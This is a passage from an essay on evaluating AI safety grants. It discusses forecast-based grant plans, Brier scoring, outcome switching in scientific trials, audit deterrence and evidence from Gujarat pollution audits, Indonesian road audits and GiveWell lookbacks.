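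The plan still leaves some room for reinterpretation, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a reform was "meaningful" or whether the group had laid the groundwork for a bill. The plan also gives separate probabilities for passing the House and the Senate but not for passing both, which a bill must do to become law. For the PROVE IT Act, the chance of passing both would be 6% if the two votes were independent and could be as high as 20% if they were closely linked.

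A larger problem is that the probabilities do not separate the group's contribution from everyone else's. Many organisations wanted permitting reform, and a bill with a 65% chance of passing might have had a 62% chance without this group. A funder could ask for both numbers. Nobody can check the second, but a group that claimed to have raised the chance from 10% to 65% would at least have to explain how.

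People disagree about how much time such plans take. The adviser estimated about half a day for the grantee. Someone who had done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. The adviser, who has also worked for charities, answered that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes because each entry needs only a "passed" or "didn't pass".

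Both may be right, because reporting on a plan is much quicker than negotiating one. The adviser recommends that donors giving over $1 million a year hire a specialist, partly because of the negotiation. Spending one day on a plan for each of Coefficient's 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 would have taken one grantmaker about 45 weeks. The adviser and the critic agreed that funders should share indicators. The adviser suggested that funders settle this among themselves, since a grantee has little power to insist on it. More would then depend on each indicator, as with any shared metric.

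### Why accuracy scores reward easy targets

Once grantees have stated probabilities, a funder can measure how accurate those forecasts were. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

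Suppose a target has a true probability *p* and the grantee states *q*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the expected penalty added by misstating the probability. It is zero only if the grantee is honest, so the Brier score rewards honesty for any given target. For example, a grantee that believes its bill has a 40% chance of passing but reports 70% adds 0.09 to its expected penalty.

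But an honest grantee still has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on the target it chose. This is 0.25 for a target with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. If all 12 probabilities in the climate group's plan were exactly right, its expected score would be about 0.19, four times as bad as that of a group that listed only 95% targets. Even if the second group carelessly said 100% every time, its expected score would be only 0.05.

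The Brier score can also reward failure. A group that gives its own bill a 20% chance of passing gets a penalty of 0.04 if the bill fails and 0.64 if it passes. If its funding depended only on accuracy, the group would be better off if the bill failed. A funder should therefore reward success separately and use accuracy scores only to check whether grantees are honest about their chances.

That check takes a long time for any one grantee. Suppose a group forecasts an 80% chance of meeting each target when the true chance is 60%. A funder would need about 36 independent targets to have an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration by the usual statistical standard. At six targets a year, this would take six years, and probably longer, because one election can decide several targets at once. The funder can learn much sooner whether its grantees as a whole exaggerate by pooling their forecasts.

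A funder could discourage easy targets by writing the questions itself. It could ask every policy group whether a reporting law will pass by the end of 2028, so no group could raise its score by picking an easier question. This would show which groups understand politics, but a group that predicts well may be bad at changing anything, and common questions will miss much of what a specialist does. Alternatively, the funder could let grantees choose their targets and ask outsiders to forecast the same ones. A grantee would get no credit for a target that outsiders also put at 95%. But outsiders have to be paid, and they may know too little about an obscure technical standard to give a useful estimate.

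Another remedy is to judge ambition separately. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) proposes that reviewers of scientific grants forecast both the chance that a project reaches a milestone and the social impact if it does. Multiplying the two gives an expected value. A target with a 95% chance of success and an impact of 1 unit scores 0.95, while one with a 25% chance and an impact of 10 units scores 2.5, so the grantee has a reason to aim higher.

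With this method, the funder can later check whether a project reached its milestone, but in AI safety it can't check what the milestone was worth. If the ambitious target was really worth 3 units, its score should have been 0.75, and the easy target was the better choice. Grantees would also have a reason to exaggerate their targets' importance. It would help if reviewers with no stake in the grant rated importance before seeing the grantee's estimate, but they would still be guessing.

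### Evidence from science

Scientists have used the same two tricks as grantees. A researcher can test many hypotheses and publish the one that worked, or find a surprising pattern and write the paper as if they had predicted it. Since about 2013, many scientists have tried to prevent this by fixing their plans in advance, which has produced a good deal of evidence on how well it works.

Journals review registered reports and agree to publish them before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the registered reports were direct replications, perhaps of experiments that somebody doubted, but without them the figure was still only 50%,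 according to the study's preprint.

Some of this gap may come from selection. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) point out that researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, since the journal will publish the paper even if the hypothesis fails. The format may also attract unusually careful researchers, who would have reported their failures anyway. The study did not measure how likely the hypotheses were to be true, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to more honest reporting.

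An older example from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, partly avoids this problem. One journal began publishing registered reports alongside ordinary papers in 1976. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 of these papers, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. If psychic powers do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, which is much closer to the rate in registered reports. The gap did not seem to come from differences in topic. But researchers chose which format to use, and the more careful ones may have preferred registration.

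A registered report combines a fixed plan with a journal's promise to publish whatever the result. The promise removes much of the reason to exaggerate, as lowering the stakes does in the score model. A funder could make an equivalent promise not to deny a grantee its next grant for missing its targets, but few would.

Evidence on plans without such a promise is weaker. Psychologists matched 193 pre-registered studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. But the pre-registered studies were better planned. Their median sample was 216 people rather than 116, and 55% of them had calculated how many people they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Again, this may be because researchers who pre-register are more conscientious.

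The plan's level of detail seems to matter. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. In 83 of these articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, but only 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan, which sets out which hypotheses the researchers will test and how.

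The economists looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. One sign is a surplus of barely significant results. Registration alone made no clear difference, but among registered trials, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there was not.

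These figures warrant some caution because the difference in borderline results appeared at the 5% significance threshold but not at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan looked better than registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials, which suggests that selection may explain part of the result. The economists also call the comparison of trials with and without plans exploratory, because they did not pre-register it.

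Brodeur and colleagues also found that some researchers registered outcomes as vague as "health outcomes", which could cover almost anything they later measured. An AI policy group that registers "increased awareness among policymakers" would have the same freedom. About a third of the estimates in articles on registered trials concerned outcomes that the registration had not described. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefits may shrink if funders or journals make plans compulsory, because people who are required to write them may do it badly.

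### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Leading medical journals have refused to publish unregistered trials since about 2005. Researchers normally register a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, and anyone can compare it with the published article.

Many articles nevertheless report outcomes that differ from those registered. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of 27 studies, found that the median study identified a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, from 2019, found a discrepancy in 33.4% of trials and larger reported treatment effects in trials with a changed outcome. One would expect these larger effects if researchers were picking the outcomes that looked best.

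The totals are larger when researchers count every outcome rather than only the primary one. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked new trials in five leading medical journals and wrote correction letters about 58 misreported trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the articles on all 67 trials the project checked left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, or about five of each per trial.

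Not all outcome switching is gaming. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had switched their primary outcome. The reviewers could judge the effect of the switch in 16 of them, and it favoured a significant result in only six. Other switches may have been careless or made for a good scientific reason. But none of the 23 articles mentioned the change, so readers could not tell why it was made.

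Dates are particularly easy to change. Of the 285 gastroenterology and liver trials in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 had a major discrepancy, most often measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered. A policy group could do the same by counting a bill that passed a year late as a success. Without a fixed deadline, the group's prediction could never be proven wrong, so the group should report the delay, even though the bill may still be a real achievement.

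Filing a grantee's plan has little effect unless an audit compares it with the results. Even in medicine, where registries are public and the stakes are high, about a third of trials depart from their main registered outcome.

### Funders' forecasts about their own grants

Funders have tried this method on themselves. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organisation began recording numerical predictions behind its decisions, especially about grants, in early 2016. By March 2022, its staff had made 2,850 predictions. Typical ones gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

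*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers the 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The predictions were well calibrated overall, so events given a 30% chance, for example, happened roughly 30% of the time. But staff rarely identified which events were very likely or very unlikely. Prieto suggests that this is because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

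The record also shows overconfidence, since events given at least a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight predictions fell in this range, so this may be mostly bad luck. A reader of the report suggested another explanation, which is that someone who wants a grant approved has a reason to sound certain. Grant investigators can therefore game a forecast too, even though they don't receive the money.

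Open Philanthropy's forecasters had more freedom than a funder should give grantees. They chose their own questions and, as the main contact with the grantee, usually scored the answers themselves. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 487 had no score yet. Staff were waiting to score many of these until the grant came up for renewal, so the scored predictions may not be typical. Prieto found no clear sign that longer-range predictions were less accurate, but staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

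GiveWell had some of the same difficulties in global health, where results are easier to measure. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had been resolved. Events that staff considered unlikely happened a little more often than predicted, and likely ones a little less often. Staff and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, for example, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its April 2023 estimate of a water treatment programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level. By then, it didn't have enough new data to make the estimate.

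GiveWell has also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and offered prizes for useful comments. An AI safety funder could do the same to find out whether outsiders think a grantee's targets are easy, as long as the questions reveal nothing confidential.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a newer accuracy record since it changed its name. It says that its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grants, although it closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. In a 2026 update on its programme for organisations that raise money for charities, it reports that most of the ten grantees from one funding round were meeting or exceeding their original forecasts, but it does not publish those forecasts. If they were middle estimates, about half of the grantees should have fallen short, so the result could mean that the grantees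 did unusually well or that somebody set the forecasts low.

None of these records shows whether forecasts improved the choice of grants or reduced gaming, because none has a comparison group.

### When plans go stale

The main objection to fixing plans in advance is that AI changes too quickly. A group may plan its year around a bill that fails in March, or around testing a model that hardly anyone uses by September. It must then either waste the rest of the grant on the original plan or drop the plan and look like a failure.

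Development agencies have had this problem for decades. Around 1970, the US Agency for International Development introduced the logical framework, a table listing a project's activities, outputs, purpose, wider goal, indicators, sources of evidence and assumptions. Many other donors later required one. Critics complained that staff often filled in the table to satisfy a donor after they had already designed the project. In 2000, the development scholar Des Gasper warned of "lock-frames", which hold a project to its original plan and prevent staff from learning as they go.

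There is some evidence that rigid control does most harm when conditions are unpredictable. *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2018) compared more than 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies. Agencies that gave their field staff more freedom did better than tightly controlled ones in unpredictable places, while control worked better for tasks such as building roads, where progress is easy to measure. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agencies differed in many other ways and mostly rated their own projects, but AI policy is much more like the unpredictable cases than like building a road.

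The usual reply is that grantees should be free to change their plans as long as they record the date of and reason for each change. Brodeur and colleagues take this view of economics, where a trial may run into unexpected problems or researchers may think of a better analysis. They want journals to encourage or require authors to identify every departure from the plan.

Few people seem to explain changes to their plans voluntarily. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of the 212 trials that could be checked had switched their primary outcome. Researchers had plenty of good reasons to change course during the pandemic, but only 16 of the 104 articles gave one. A funder would therefore have to require grantees to file amendments explaining their changes.

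Grantees can also game amendments by withdrawing targets they are about to miss. Suppose a group has ten targets, each with a 50% chance of success, and five are going to fail. If it sees three of the failures coming and withdraws those targets, it can report five successes out of seven, or 71%. The funder can prevent this by keeping withdrawn targets in the record and reporting the result as five successes, two failures and three withdrawals. It can then judge whether the reasons for the withdrawals make sense.

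The grantee should also give a new probability with each amendment. If the chance of passing a bill falls from 60% to 10% because a key legislator loses an election, the record should contain both numbers and the date of the election. Evaluators can easily check an amendment that cites a public event, and they should be more suspicious of one that cites "changing priorities" a week before the deadline.

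A plan can allow for some changes from the start. The climate group did this when it named a fallback in case its permitting bill failed and made the forecast depend on who controlled the House. An AI policy group could similarly plan to move from national to state legislation if its bill has not left committee by June. Funders can also fix only the intended results and leave the activities open, so that a group can replace a report with a series of briefings without asking permission.

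The plan must also be quick to write. Reviewing a registered report before the research begins typically adds several months, according to Chambers and Tzavella. An AI safety plan that took that long to negotiate could be out of date before the grant began. Detailed plans are hardest on researchers with little time or help, so a funder might ask an independent researcher for two or three targets and a large institute for a full chain.

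Exploratory research needs a different kind of plan, because the researchers do not yet know what they will find. A team developing a way to detect hidden flaws in AI models cannot honestly promise that it will work, but it can promise to test the method on ten models with deliberately planted flaws by December 2027, and to abandon it if it finds fewer than two of the flaws. The funder would then be paying for the test's result, whether positive or negative, so the team would have no need to present a failure as a success.

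## Independent audits after the work is done

In a retrospective audit, an auditor compares what a grant achieved with the grantee's plan, the grantee's later claims or the funder's expectations. Funders can then find out which of their judgements were wrong. The prospect of an audit can also deter grantees from exaggerating, but only if auditors are likely to notice and grantees have something to lose.

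### What an audit can check

Suppose a training programme says it turned 40 people into AI safety researchers. An auditor can check the facts by asking the 40 people whether they took the course and where they work now. This might take a few days and should give a clear answer.

The programme's effect is harder to estimate, because some of the 40 would have become researchers anyway. If 30 would have, the programme added only ten. The auditor could look at what happened to applicants the programme narrowly rejected, but those applicants may have been less able to begin with, or may have joined a rival programme.

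An auditor can also review the funder's decision by asking whether the grant was a good bet given what the funder knew at the time. A grant with a 20% chance of great success will probably fail, but making it may still have been the right decision. In GiveWell's webinar transcript *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff separate delays they could have foreseen from those they could not. They think they should have allowed for the presidential election that delayed a malaria vaccine project in Kenya, but not for the Covid-19 pandemic, which delayed a programme in Tanzania.

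An auditor who confirms that all 40 researchers exist has not shown that the programme made a difference, but the programme may still tell donors that it passed an audit.

An audit is independent if the organisation under review does not choose or pay the auditor and cannot suppress the result. A grantee that can choose among several consultants has reason to pick a lenient one, even if the funder pays. A consultant paid by the grantee will want it to hire them again. If grantees can suppress unfavourable reports, donors will see only favourable ones. The same conditions apply to reviews of a funder's decisions, because funders also want to impress donors.

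### When overstating results stops paying

Suppose a grantee gains *G* by overstating its results, perhaps through a larger renewal grant. The funder audits a randomly chosen share *p* of its grants, and every audit exposes any overstatement. A grantee that the auditor catches loses the gain and a further amount *L*, such as future grants from this funder and others. Its expected profit from overstating is

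(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Overstating therefore stops paying when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is $200,000 and *L* is $1 million, the funder must audit more than one grant in six. If audits detect only half of overstatements, the funder must audit more than one in three. The table gives the audit rate needed for a gain of $200,000.

| Further loss if caught | Audits detect all overstatements | Audits detect half | Audits detect a fifth |
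|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $500,000 | 29% | 57% | Impossible |
| $1 million | 17% | 33% | 83% |

Where the table says "impossible", overstating would pay even if the funder audited every grant.

Auditing very rarely and punishing very heavily could in theory save a funder money, but most AI safety groups have too little to lose for very low audit rates to work. At a 1% audit rate, deterring this grantee would take a further loss of $19.8 million. A group that expects to close soon has no future grants at risk, so even frequent audits may not deter it. Funders may also be reluctant to punish. If they cut off only half of the grantees they catch, the expected further loss in the example falls from $1 million to $500,000, and the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 17% to 29%.

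The condition assumes that grantees know the audit rate and care only about average profit. Many would not lie even if they were never audited, and a group that dislikes risk might stop exaggerating at a lower audit rate than the condition requires. The condition is most useful for showing that an audit programme can fail because of poor detection or weak penalties, no matter how many grants the funder audits.

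Audits are likely to be poor at detecting false claims in AI safety, because nobody can disprove a claim to have "shaped the debate" on regulation without an agreed definition of what that means. If audits detect only a tenth of false claims, auditing every grant would deter the grantee in the example only if the grantee stood to lose more than $1.8 million. Targets set in advance would make false claims easier to detect.

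Auditors can also condemn honest grantees by mistake. If Coefficient had audited a third of its 226 public AI safety grants from 2025, and auditors had made this mistake with 5% of honest grantees, about four honest groups could have lost future funding. Grantees should therefore be able to respond to a draft report, but not block it.

### Who pays the auditor: pollution in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an audit each year. Auditors measure a plant's pollution on three visits and report to the plant and the state regulator. To prevent collusion, the original scheme let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors.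 They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510), while a proper audit cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping tests.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The economists randomly selected 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Outside experts measured the pollution again after a random 20% of the audit visits. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy.

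Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* by J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit reports falsely reported pollution below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such false reports. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more accurate in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

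The plants also reduced their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as closure, for readings far above the limit. In 2015, Gujarat required auditors to be assigned at random across the state.

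The experiment is strong evidence that auditors bias their reports in an organisation's favour when that organisation hires them, and that the three-year limit on auditing the same plant had not solved the problem. However, the economists introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

In a parallel experiment, the regulator inspected a random half of a larger group of plants more often, at 3.14 visits a year compared with 1.39 for the rest. It cited the plants in this half for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties. In the deterrence condition, *p* more than doubled while *L* hardly changed. Pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis.

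Duflo and colleagues also warn against relying on rare checks with heavy penalties. When checks are rare, each one matters more to the people under review, and they have fewer checkers to bribe.

AI safety funders could pay into a common pool, have a coordinator assign auditors at random, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. But the auditors in Gujarat measured chemicals with standard equipment, so two competent auditors should have obtained similar results. Two honest auditors of an AI policy group might disagree completely. Comparing their reports would show how often auditors agree, not how often they are right, and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to give conventional opinions.

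### The threat of an audit: roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured how people behave when they expect an audit. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to use government grants to surface dirt roads, at an average cost of about $8,900 per project. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned after winning the money but before starting work that the agency would certainly audit them and read out its findings at a public meeting.

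Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. Engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. Because builders always lose some material, the team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

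Missing spending averaged 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), but it was slightly larger and significant when Olken included related work such as culverts and retaining walls (p = 0.034). The threat of an audit alone seems to have caused the improvement, because villages that were also audited during construction did no better than those audited only after the engineers had measured the road.

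About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faults such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which do not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment and lost votes. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Like the inspections in Gujarat, these results suggest an audit's effect depends heavily on what happens to the people it exposes.

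The officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. The officials may have been making up for lost income, although Olken notes that relatives may have been more reliable workers. Similarly, a grantee that expects an auditor to verify its meetings with legislators may stop inventing meetings and hold more pointless ones instead.

Olken also tried to involve villagers by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Some villagers also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure significantly reduced missing spending on average. The forms seemed to help when schools handed them out but not when neighbourhood heads did, and villagers who received them through the heads returned more favourable comments. An auditor who interviews only people the grantee recommends will have the same problem.

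Audits may also weaken informal monitoring. In another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the Indonesian data and found that involving villagers had a large effect where there was no audit but no effect where there was one. If this is right, people may watch less carefully when they think a professional is watching. AI safety funders learn a good deal from grantees' colleagues, who might report fewer concerns if they expected auditors to find the problems.

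### GiveWell's lookbacks

GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, calls its reviews of past grants "lookbacks". Staff typically do them two to three years after making a grant, comparing a new estimate of its impact with the original. The first two, described in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, covered grants in Nigeria, and both original estimates were badly wrong.

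GiveWell reviewed a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. It had expected the grant to prevent about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell thinks economies of scale, savings by New Incentives and a fall in the Nigerian currency lowered the cost. It had not worked out how much each contributed, which matters because New Incentives deserves credit for the savings it found but not for the change in the exchange rate.

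The other was a $7.5 million grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements. For the $5.5 million spent in the first two years, GiveWell reduced its estimate of deaths prevented from 2,200 to 450. New data suggested that fewer children were short of vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements without the grant. These were mistakes in GiveWell's forecast, so it would have been unfair to cut off the grantee as a punishment, though the new estimate may have been a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

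GiveWell published these findings on 9 July 2025 and discovered an error 12 days later. It had estimated that its $120 million of funding for New Incentives would prevent about 27,000 deaths, but the corrected figure was about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that emphasising the full $120 million had been misleading, because New Incentives had not yet spent it all, and switched the emphasis to the initial $17 million.

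Inflated figures can go unnoticed for years. GiveWell's 2026 webinar summary, *Looking Back to Give Better*, describes a grant of around $65 million to Evidence Action for dispensers that let people add chlorine to their drinking water. Evidence Action installed about as many dispensers as planned, and its own monitoring suggested that people were using them. Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. GiveWell and Evidence Action commissioned independent surveys, which led GiveWell to conclude that only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had estimated, and it did not renew the funding.

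GiveWell's staff think most of the discrepancy arose because fieldworkers departed from written procedures, for example when choosing households or reading chlorine tests. Small errors like these can multiply, so that four errors that each inflate a figure by a third together roughly triple it. GiveWell does not accuse anyone of deliberate exaggeration, but it had checked the monitoring procedure beforehand and was still wrong by a factor of three about something fairly easy to measure. It noticed only because it happened to fund another study in an overlapping area.

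Other results from 2026 were better. GiveWell found that malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been about as cost-effective as expected. To check this, staff compared the survival of children born just before and just after nets reached their province, and found that the nets cut the risk of death by about a quarter. GiveWell also found that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron and vitamins to flour in India, had done far better than expected, and it renewed its support with $10 million over two years.

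The GiveWell lookback most relevant to AI policy covers $13 million in grants to Results for Development, which advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of health facilities stocking the recommended antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government already wanted to increase supplies and might have managed it alone, so GiveWell looked at medicines the project had not targeted. Their availability had also improved, but more slowly. A GiveWell researcher then visited Tanzania, where officials confirmed that the advisers had helped them forecast demand for the drug.

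An auditor of an AI policy group could similarly compare the provisions the group supported with others in the same bill. This comparison would overstate the influence of a group that chose provisions likely to pass anyway, so the auditor should also ask the people who drafted the bill why they included those provisions.

Adam Salisbury, who led GiveWell's reviews of advisory grants, concluded that funders should not rely too much on a specific chain of steps, because governments often change their priorities. GiveWell now gives more weight to whether a grantee has a good relationship with the government. This may make sense in Tanzania, but AI safety groups with good contacts already find it easier to raise their scores.

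GiveWell audits its own grants, so the lookbacks are only partly independent. It chooses which grants to review, pays for the reviews and decides what to publish. It chose the first two partly because they were large or important and could inform upcoming decisions. To its credit, it has published several embarrassing findings and hired outsiders to collect some of the data. But readers cannot tell how the unreviewed grants turned out. GiveWell could address this by selecting some grants at random.

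### Reviews of AI safety grants

There is much less to report in AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants from a fund that supported AI safety and other work on the long-term future. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two relevant forums but did not contact most of the grantees. He sorted the grants as follows.

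| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations. Sempere could not assess six of the others, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Sempere first suspected that grantees with little online presence had achieved little, but follow-up enquiries showed that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An auditor who relies on public information will therefore favour grantees who publicise their work.

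Even the clearer cases required a lot of judgement. The fund had given $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The average audience per video rose from about 20,000 before the grant to 107,000 after, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which nobody had measured.

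Sempere skipped another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private, partly because public criticism might distress people who had taken reasonable risks and partly because the assessments could be wrong. Some of the fund's managers saw them and found them at least somewhat useful. Keeping the assessments private was considerate, but it limited their deterrent effect, since a grantee with a poor result had little to fear from other funders.

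A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund later agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The manager said the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. The fund does not appear to have published them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluations were poor or the fund just disliked their findings. The manager also said that the fund's most notable advocacy grants were private, which would have made it nearly impossible for outsiders to audit them.

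According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund closed in 2026 because its managers had other work they considered more valuable and because some of the grants they were most excited about created legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more was to go to a new Transformative AI Fund with different managers.

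The new fund has a different name because the old managers thought their track record depended mostly on particular people's judgement. If so, auditors should keep records on individual evaluators as well as on funds. Some of the old managers planned to keep making grants through the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons, where donors could use such records to decide whose advice to follow.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, reviews the organisations that select grants. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the Long-Term Future Fund as a top-rated fund. That year, Giving What We Can also reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and disclosed a conflict of interest, because it had initiated the fund in 2022 and handled its publicity. By the end of the next round, it had covered seven programmes, according to *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*.

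These reviews mainly examine how an organisation makes decisions. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can checked three of GiveWell's analyses in detail and decided to keep relying on GiveWell. It decided not to rely on the Happier Lives Institute yet, partly because the institute had used inconsistent assumptions across evaluations, but stressed that the institute's recommended charities might still be excellent. Reviewers can find flaws in a funder's reasoning without measuring the results of its grants, which makes this kind of review more practical for AI safety than estimating how much risk the grants removed.

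The 2025 round covered only those two organisations, neither of which focuses on AI. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund among the next priorities, two years after their last review. No new review of the Long-Term Future Fund appears to have come out before the fund closed.

There appear to be no published independent audits of AI safety grantees from 2025 or 2026, though funders may have commissioned some privately. The nearest thing is a set of forecasts that an auditor could check later. For example, the forecasting company FutureSearch thought it unlikely that two organisations would officially document their use of tools from Transluce, an AI research laboratory, after 1 August 2026. One reason was that many AI companies and government institutes already use the tools without saying so publicly. An auditor who looked only at public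 documents would miss that influence.

### Paying for results afterwards

Some people have proposed making payment depend on a later judgement. With retroactive funding, a funder rewards work that has already proved useful. An impact certificate lets an investor pay for a project at the start and collect whatever a funder later decides it was worth. The funder can wait for evidence, and investors have a reason to look for projects that will succeed. Manifund tried impact certificates on a small scale with forecasting projects in 2023.

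However, this also increases the incentive to inflate results, because more depends on the final evaluation. In the 2000s, the vaccine alliance Gavi paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys. Governments had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested the number was 7.4 million. Gavi had paid about $290 million, roughly twice what the survey figures would have justified. Some of the gap may have been due to poor records, but governments had a clear incentive not to correct errors in their favour.

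Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects, because their price cannot fall below zero. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 worth of harm, but an investor who receives $100,000 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly would receive $50,000 on average, and so could expect to profit by funding it for $40,000. AI safety projects could have this problem if, for example, they publish research that might help someone build more dangerous systems.

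### Costs and delays

Simple audits can be cheap compared with the money they protect. The new system in Gujarat cost about $580 more per plant each year, including $180 for the repeat measurements. In Indonesia, an audit cost about $335, or nearly 4% of the average road project. After allowing for the cost of raising taxes and the villagers' time, Olken estimated a net benefit of about $245 per village.

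Reviews that require more judgement take much longer. Giving What We Can spent about 20 working days on each organisation in 2025 and still described itself as very short of time. At that rate, auditing a third of Coefficient's 2025 grants would take six to seven people a full year. If auditors only checked facts and spent two days on each grant, one person could audit the same number in about 30 weeks.

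AI has made some of this work faster. GiveWell used Anthropic's Claude Code to help analyse the survival data from Congo, and used other AI tools to process interview transcripts. Staff still had to check the analysis. An AI safety funder could also use AI to help compare a group's publications with the wording of laws, but it would still need people to interview officials in confidence.

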